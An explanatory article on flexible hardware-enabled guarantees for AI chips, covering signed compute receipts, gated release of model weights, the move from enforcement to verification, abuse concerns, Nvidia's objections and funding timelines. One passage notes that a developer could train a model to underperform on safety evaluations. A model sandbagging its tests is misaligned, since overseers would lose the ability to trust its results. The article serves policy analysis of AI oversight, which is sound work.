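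Verification could also apply to the AI chips' work. In one of the two methods Dalrymple mentions, the developer submits a complete description of a computation before it starts. The guarantee processors verify that the whole plan follows the rules, and each then checks that its own chip is carrying out its part of the plan. But in many modern models the path data takes depends on its content, so nobody can write out every step in advance. Rice's theorem, a mathematical result, also limits what any general method can decide about a program's behaviour. Petrie and Aarne prefer the other method, in which the processors log each operation as it happens and check the log against the rules. This avoids both problems, but the check covers only what the chips have done so far.

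No comparable proof exists for the enclosure. Dalrymple argues that protecting it should be physically possible, because every volume has a surface and signals weaken with distance. Engineers could therefore list every way for information to escape and block each one with noise. This is encouraging, but nobody can prove that such a list is complete. World models pose a similar difficulty, though they have to cover much more.

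The experts' assessment of physical protection has also become less favourable. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could break the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, at an unknown cost per device. If software proofs became easier to produce, physical attacks would still be possible and would make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

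### Counting computation with signed receipts

The simplest rule to enforce or verify is a limit on the computation used to train a model. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer trains a model in three data halls, A, B and C. Each hall counts as one large flexHEG device, with 10,000 chips behind a single guarantee processor. These numbers are invented.

Hall A contributes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, hall B 3 × 10²⁴ and hall C 2 × 10²⁴, and each guarantee processor signs a receipt for its share. The processors combine the receipts into a total of 9 × 10²⁴, then simplify this to the signed claim "under 10²⁵ FLOP". A rival state can check the signature and see that the model is within the limit, but it does not learn the exact total, how the developer divided the work, or anything about the model's design.

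The addition is complicated because the halls exchange results throughout training. If hall A sends its work to hall B and later receives an improved version back, a single running total will count A's work twice. The table shows this example in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Step | Single running total | Separate entry for each hall |
|---|---|---|
| A does 4 and sends the result to B | 4 | A 4 |
| B does 3 and sends the result back to A | 7 | A 4, B 3 |
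| A combines B's result with its own | 11 | A 4, B 3 |
| A sends the result to C, which does 2 | 13 | A 4, B 3, C 2 (total 9) |

The running total would wrongly show a violation at the third step. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each device keep a separate entry for every source and send the whole log along with its data. The receiving device adds any new sources to its own log and keeps the higher figure for sources already listed. The log would take up about 30 megabytes for a million sources, which is small compared with the data that AI chips normally exchange.

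Data from outside the system also needs an explanation, because earlier computation could have produced it. The log would record a digital fingerprint of the data, which an auditor could match to material they had already inspected.

The three receipts show that this model is within the limit, but not that the developer has trained nothing larger. Showing that requires compute accounting, the method from Petrie and colleagues that matches receipts against a data centre's whole capacity. If each chip can perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the three halls can perform about 31 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a 30-day month. The training run accounts for 9 × 10²⁴. If the developer produced receipts for another 15 × 10²⁴ used to serve customers, and the guarantee processors certified that the remaining 7 × 10²⁴ was idle capacity, there would be none left for a hidden run.

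The accounts would have to be quite accurate. In this example, the known run is only 1 × 10²⁴ below the limit, so an unexplained gap larger than that, or about 3% of the month's capacity, could conceal a violation. The processors would also have to account for the time chips lose waiting for data. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to measure a chip's work, including its built-in counters, the code it runs and its power use, but they do not say how accurate each would be.

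### Releasing model weights and trading permits

In Dalrymple's more ambitious examples, the chip sets conditions on what a developer may do with a model. For a training run above a certain size, the guarantee processor could keep the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior) encrypted until the model passed required tests. One test could use the AI chip to run a second AI system that searches for ways to make the new model misbehave. The developer could take the weights out only if that search found nothing serious.

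This would show that a developer ran the tests on the right model, but the release decision would be only as reliable as the tests. Petrie and colleagues say that designing evaluations that still work when a developer has trained the model to underperform on them is a very difficult open problem.

Dalrymple also suggests tradable permits for running advanced AI agents, like the medallions some cities require for taxis. If the world had only 50,000 permits, companies could bid for and trade them, but nobody could run millions of agents in one data centre. The chips could enforce the limit fairly easily. It would be much harder to write a rule that distinguishes advanced agents from other programs precisely enough for a guarantee processor to apply.

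## How their position changed from enforced rules towards verification

A guarantee processor could enforce a rule or only help the chip's owner prove that they followed it. If the rule limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, an enforcing chip stops the run at the limit. A verifying chip lets the run continue, but the developer can no longer get a signed receipt for a total under 10²⁵ FLOP and has to explain this to anyone who expected one.

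The early texts on flexHEGs combined enforcement and verification. The August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, listed private checks on training data alongside hard limits on training runs. But its main aim was enforcement, so that every major power could be confident that "no player has the technical option of unilaterally violating" the rules. Because the chips would check compliance themselves, nobody would need chip registries, location tracking "or even human inspections". Since April 2025, Ammann and Dalrymple have given verification a larger role, though not consistently.

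### What the April 2025 report gave up

In Dalrymple's original vision, chips would enforce international rules by themselves and report to nobody. In an appendix to their report, Petrie and colleagues, who include Ammann and Dalrymple, explain why key parts of this vision are probably infeasible, technically and politically, at least in early versions.

A chip cannot detect whether someone using AI to search a computer system for vulnerabilities plans to repair the flaws or exploit them, because the computation looks the same either way. Many safety properties of frontier models also lack a definition precise enough for a chip to test, especially if the developer is trying to cheat. Guaranteed safe AI has the same difficulty defining its specifications precisely.

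This undermines the promise of privacy, because if a question can't be settled on the chip alone, the chip's owner has to share some information with someone who can settle it. Petrie and colleagues also think it implausible that anyone could justify near-total trust in such a device before it was in wide use. So within eight months, the authors had brought back two measures that flexHEGs were supposed to make unnecessary. Early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of the chips' owners and locations.

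States might also see binding international rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

Dalrymple wanted to permanently ban certain future rules so that no later authority could, for example, make chips report on their owners. Such bans would be very hard to build. Engineers would need a formal language for writing rules, and would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home" in it. The language would have to be general enough for rules nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what each rule allows. A bottom layer of firmware that nobody could change would enforce the bans, so its designers would have to get it right the first time. Even if all this worked, the people in charge of the rules might not agree to limit their own power.

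Petrie and colleagues conclude that a chip that only verifies, with no way to force updates on its owner, is probably the best way to keep the spirit of the original idea. They might add "binding commitments", which are rules that owners place on their own chips for a fixed time and cannot lift early. For example, a developer could promise not to start any training run above a certain size for six months, and its rivals could check that its chips would block one.

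### What verification gains and loses

Verification offers a way around the specification problem, though it doesn't solve it. An enforced rule needs a test that runs automatically. With verification, an owner can show detailed records to a person when no such test exists. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the other side's representative could study the records in a controlled setting and take away only what they remember. An AI agent might eventually do this job and report only its conclusion. The owner loses some privacy, but somebody can exercise judgement. This is probably the best reason for the move towards verification, because it would apply even if the hardware worked perfectly.

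Aarne and Petrie had another reason, which came up with their game model. A state can respond to cheating faster if its own chips are unrestricted. They also describe a worse case, in which one state secretly finds a flaw that frees large numbers of its chips from the rules. If every rule change needs unanimous approval, that state can keep everyone else's chips restricted by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make binding rules unacceptable to many important states.

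However, verification only works on chips that people can find. A government could move several thousand chips to a secret site and report them stolen. As long as some chips really do go missing, nobody could be sure that it was lying. Chips that enforce rules themselves would refuse forbidden work wherever they ended up. They would also help against smugglers and terrorists, who have no interest in proving that they comply. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving chips licences that authorities could decline to renew if the chips went missing, but this would bring back a form of remote shutdown.

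Binding rules would also be safer if a few hours of cheating could cause a catastrophe or secure a decisive lead. In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find this particularly plausible. Their judgement depends on how quickly a state could turn computing power into an advantage, so it may become less sound as AI systems improve.

They consider a compromise promising. Chips would block the few kinds of training that the hardware could detect as especially dangerous, and states would expect verified test results for other powerful models.

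### Why enforcement did not disappear

Two months after the report, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse again required prevention. In their essay, the processor blocks any training run that exceeds a limit or has not passed a required evaluation. They warn that states may reject chips that "call home", and propose checking compliance on the chip instead. They do not mention that Ammann and her co-authors had just judged fully automatic checking unlikely to be feasible. The two positions are compatible, because limits on computation are among the easiest rules for a chip to check, but the essay alone gives a more optimistic picture.

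In August 2025, Ammann and Dalrymple described a processor that could verify claims about a chip and "optionally" enforce them. Enforcement was no longer the purpose. The hardware itself has changed less than its proposed use. Their list of components still includes an interlock on the chip's data path, a way to update the rules, and a mechanism that disables the chip after tampering. With different firmware, much the same device could enforce rules.

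### The fear of abuse

That matters to anyone worried that a future government might use these chips to monitor what companies compute, shut down their machines remotely, or control everyone else's AI.

In response to concerns about surveillance, Aarne and Petrie say that owners always know what they are proving through verification and can refuse. A law could punish refusal, though, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that governments might compel owners to share information. They also point out that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. Reliable built-in reporting could still make such surveillance cheaper.

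Remote shutdown is mainly a risk if chips need licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. Small clusters could always be free to run anything. Authorities could also irrevocably approve some workloads, such as running models they had confirmed to be safe. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

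An open design would help outsiders look for hidden controls, and a quorum would prevent one state from setting the rules alone. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign each change. A majority can extend the current rules when they expire, so one state cannot extract concessions by blocking renewal. The drawback of requiring unanimity for changes is that the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant member accepts. Unanimity also allows the case described earlier, in which a state escapes the rules and then vetoes their removal for everyone else.

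A verification-only chip would avoid most of these problems because nobody could use it to stop a computation. But this protects owners only if nobody else can change the chip's verification-only setting. Giving up forced updates would protect owners, although some would then keep running old firmware with known flaws. Other parties could respond by refusing to trust receipts from those chips.

Petrie and colleagues also reply that governments alarmed enough to agree to a comprehensive system would probably impose some kind of oversight anyway, and that flexHEGs could make that oversight more private and less dependent on one country. This is a good reason to prefer flexHEGs to cruder controls, but it is less reassuring to someone who thinks governments would intervene sooner, or more often, if flexHEGs already existed.

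### Objections from Nvidia and governments

Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, has publicly rejected built-in controls. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It pointed out that medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems use Nvidia's chips. According to TweakTown's summary, *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, Nvidia argued that mandatory controls would create security risks, undermine trust and harm American interests, and said it preferred software features that users control.

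A Chinese regulator had recently summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its chips, as MLex reported in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Meanwhile, the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have required advanced American chips to have built-in location verification.

Nvidia's post objects to controls that could disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent". That objection applies to remote off switches, but not to proofs that a chip's owner chooses to provide. The Chinese regulator's suspicion is harder to answer. If the regulator does not trust an ordinary Nvidia chip, it has little reason to trust one with an extra American processor unless its own experts can examine the design and the factory.

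In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) expects countries that import chips to object too, because remote disablement would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over the importers' infrastructure. Ansari thinks better engineering alone cannot remove this objection.

### A commercial case and a $30 million request

In their August 2025 essay, Ammann and Dalrymple base their case on trade, exports and privacy. They say little about international agreements, the subject of Ammann's June essay. This may partly reflect the audience, since they were writing for an American think tank about how to spread AI safely. But their case also means the hardware would be useful even if countries never sign a treaty.

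They compare AI to the used-car market before the odometer. Buyers could not tell how far a car had travelled, so they were reluctant to buy, and honest sellers could not reassure them. AI developers similarly cannot currently prove how they trained a model without giving others full access to it. With the proposed hardware, a developer could show that a model had passed a safety test without handing it to an auditor. A data centre could show that nobody had sabotaged a customer's work. American companies could also export chips more widely, along with models that would run only on chips with the protections intact.

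The export argument depends on governments relaxing their controls in return. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* is more cautious about this, saying that regulators might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before lifting existing controls. The paper adds that the hardware could at least make them less likely to extend the controls to more countries.

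Ammann and Dalrymple argue that no company has built the hardware, even though many would benefit from it, because none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives, and because markets tend to underprovide public goods such as security. They propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, run either in the style of DARPA or by a non-profit set up for the purpose. The programme would work in the open and then hand the design to industry.

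The programme would aim for technology readiness level 5–6, at which a prototype works in a realistic environment. The scale runs from 1, a basic idea, to 9, a system in normal use. In 2024 the target had been level 7 or above for every component, with convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The memo then rated the components between levels 2 and 6. Even if the new programme had started as soon as the essay came out, it would have finished in mid-2028 with a less mature result than the one planned for 2025.

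### What people have built and funded

The most detailed public account of progress is *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting post from around the beginning of 2026. It reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million from SFF and the Future of Life Institute in November 2024. That month, developers demonstrated an early prototype, probably the proof of concept already under way that August. But by the time of the post there were "no active flexHEG projects", and progress seemed to have stalled.

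Developers produced a prototype before the deadline, but it fell far short of the intended standard. This is weak evidence about whether the idea can work, because the deadline was based on a concentrated research effort that never took place. The money raised was less than a seventh of what Ammann and Dalrymple later requested.

The post blames weak incentives to adopt the hardware and the high cost of developing something that may not earn much. That counts against the odometer argument, because if commercial demand were strong, chip makers should already have invested more. A few start-ups are working on parts of the problem. Tamper Sec is developing physical protection that customers could add to existing servers, and Earendil is working on hardware that destroys itself when tampered with.

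In an April 2026 assessment, Ansari put flexHEG verification in the category "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. This may be slightly harsh given the 2024 demonstration, though that device was far from secure. Hardware off switches got the same rating, so by this measure verification is no closer to being ready than enforcement. Ansari gave a lower rating, "speculative", to a scheme in which several states must approve a training run.

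The two sources give these estimates of how long the hardware would take:

| Source and type of hardware | Development | Wide deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, on-chip metering | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, fully tamper-proof chips | 3–7 years | 3–5 years | 6–12 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, tamper-evident additions to existing chips | – | – | 3–8 years |

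If work had begun in April 2026, Ansari's range would put wide deployment between late 2031 and spring 2034. The ranges are not independent, because both sources rely on estimates by Onni Aarne and colleagues, apparently from the same January 2024 report. Aarne later co-wrote the flexHEG reports. The estimates assume that chip companies would cooperate. The forecasting post describes its dates as feasible, not likely, and allows perhaps another year for governments to draft policies first.

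The shorter range in the last row favours verification. Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to defeat every attack by a state, as long as an attack leaves evidence for inspectors to find. A well-equipped laboratory might break into one chip, but it could not easily repeat this on thousands. Ansari is more worried that a state could insert a backdoor during design or manufacture and compromise a whole production run. Even ensuring that attacks leave evidence would be difficult, since commercial confidential-computing products have repeatedly turned out to have security flaws.

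Delay could also make it harder for governments to require new features in AI chips, which they can realistically do only because so few companies make the most advanced ones. Ansari warns that production may spread to more countries in roughly the time the hardware needs to mature.

### Safeguarded AI changes direction

Meanwhile, the programme that Ammann and Dalrymple ran at ARIA was moving towards software. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview published in November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. ARIA had been about to choose a team to train specialised AI for the programme's tools. But the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and he now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably not select anyone.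 ARIA's chief technology officer suggested that they stop, and they did.

ARIA moved the £18m set aside for this work to the programme's open-source toolkit. Dalrymple widened the toolkit's purpose from controlling physical systems such as power grids to verifying software and hardware more generally. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that once travelled through dedicated wires, and AI is making sophisticated attacks on them easier. Dalrymple argued that the programme needed to have an effect sooner if AI was going to change society sooner, and that work on information technology gets results faster.

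In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann made cybersecurity the first area of application. She also gave a political reason for the change. Timely agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. She does not say what changed her mind. She refers readers to the November interview for more on the programme's changes, but that interview does not discuss international agreement.

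None of this is a verdict on hardware guarantees. Ammann meant a consensus to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, and states could agree to limit training runs without agreeing to that. The commercial uses of flexHEGs need no international consensus. But the treaty version relies on many of the same governments, and it is hard to see why they would agree much more easily on chips.

Dalrymple turned to software because he thought AI was advancing too quickly for projects with slow feedback. If he is right, this is a bigger problem for the hardware proposal, because a chip that needs more than five years to reach most data centres may come too late. AI could speed up the design work and the proofs, but companies would still have to make and install the chips.

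It is unclear whether ARIA will pay for any of this. ARIA commissioned the April 2025 report, but Ammann does not mention flexHEGs in her thesis. The *Funded projects* page for Scaling Trust, a separate ARIA programme of nearly £50m, includes protected computing environments for AI agents, but none of the tooling projects listed has a title that refers to AI chips. The closest connection is in the appendix to Ammann's thesis, where her list of possible uses for the new tools includes verifying processor designs and checking firmware against a model of the hardware it runs on, both of which a guarantee processor would need.
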